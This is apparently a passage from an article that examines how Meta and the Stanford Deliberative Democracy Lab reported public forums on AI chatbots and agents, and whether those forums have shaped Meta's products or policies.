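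Human-like chatbots may have become a more awkward subject by 2026. Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 describes new controls that let parents manage their teenagers' interactions with its AI. A statement that the public wants agents to respond to emotions might have looked bad next to that. But this is a guess, and Meta may only have wanted a shorter page.

In its summary, Meta also says the results suggest that the public "in these regions" supports a vision for personalised AI, and mentions "personal superintelligence" and a future in which AI adapts to each person's needs. The forum covered five countries, which can't represent whole regions. Its participants discussed agents that remember conversations and ask questions, and nothing in the published findings shows that they considered superintelligence.

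CDDRL's brief is the most useful of the three for designers because it reports what participants were less comfortable with and which kind of consent they preferred. Meta's page reports that people want control over an agent's memory but doesn't mention that they disliked having memory on by default.

The summaries of the Industry-Wide Forum agree more closely. Meta adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were interacting with an AI agent, while the lab refers more generally to transparency and education. Meta's wording could cover both the agent's user and people who receive its messages, such as the hotel manager in Nairobi.

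Some of the differences are only numerical. Siu says Meta's two forums on chatbots and agents involved 1,500 people from six countries, but Meta's own figures add up to 2,432 people in nine. For the wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports 319 American participants and Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports 300. These discrepancies don't affect any conclusion about agents, but they are a reason to name the source when quoting a figure.

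### What the companies say they changed

When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the 2024 results, it acknowledged that people wanted to hear more about what came of the forums. It said Meta would publish more about how it was acting on the results, with updates throughout the year, and would support independent researchers from around the world in evaluating the data and publishing papers on it. The lab itself would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response.

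As of 5 June 2026, Meta's list of forums, where it promises these updates, included one product change. Meta says its 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds, to the tools for creators on its Horizon platform. That forum was not about AI agents. Meta's pages on the 2024 forum and the Industry-Wide Forum list no changes.

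Meta has named a product, mute assist, that it says its metaverse forum influenced. Its silence about agents is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that deliberation about agents has not influenced a product. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the metaverse forum is older and its results have had longer to take effect. Meta's own statement is also the only evidence that the metaverse forum had any influence.

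Meta's other descriptions of the forums' influence are vaguer. Its *Human rights report* says that consultations, including the forums with Stanford, informed its work on AI. On wearables, Meta says that its product teams "receive briefings" on the results, which identifies who hears about them but doesn't show whether the teams changed anything in response.

Meta's explanation is that the forums deal with long-term questions, so their influence may be gradual and spread over many decisions. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) similarly presents them as a source of principles for the company's long-term approach. Shortly before the 2023 forum's results came out, a Meta representative told the online publication Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system but that "the commitment is very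 real".

This is a fair point about a broad principle like transparency, which no single feature could satisfy, but some of the 2024 proposals were much more specific. For instance, Meta could say which of its products offer the active choice about memory that participants preferred, and why the others don't.

The other sponsors have said even less. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum results, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. She presented them as support for what Cohere was already doing. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, praised the collaboration. The announcement includes no statement from DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle or PayPal.

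A later product can resemble what participants asked for without having been influenced by them. AInauten's *Introducing Muse* relays Meta's 2026 description of Muse, a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Proactive agents were half the subject of the 2024 forum, but Meta has a commercial interest in agents and could well have built Muse without the forum. Agents that ask for approval before an important action are equally weak evidence of participants' influence, because coding agents are designed to do this for separate, practical reasons.

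To trace a change to a forum, an outsider would need to know what the company planned beforehand, what it decided afterwards and what else influenced the decision. Companies rarely publish their plans, but they could publish a response to each finding. For example, Meta might write that it had planned to turn memory on by default, decided after the 2024 forum to ask users to choose instead, and rejected another proposal because it would make the agent too slow. Participants could then see which of their preferences had influenced the company's decisions.

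*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr (2024), examines similar questions about earlier projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. It describes each project's purpose, remit and outcomes. The remit affects what counts as failure. If a company asks a forum to choose between two settings and then ignores the choice, the forum has failed, but a forum asked to explore principles can hardly fail in that way. The paper came out before the 2024 forum took place, so it doesn't cover what happened to the findings on agents.

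Siu, whose lab depends on companies' willingness to take part, accepts that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage public deliberation. A government could, for instance, require a company that advertises a public forum to publish the full results and respond to each one. The company could still reject what participants wanted, but it would have to say why.
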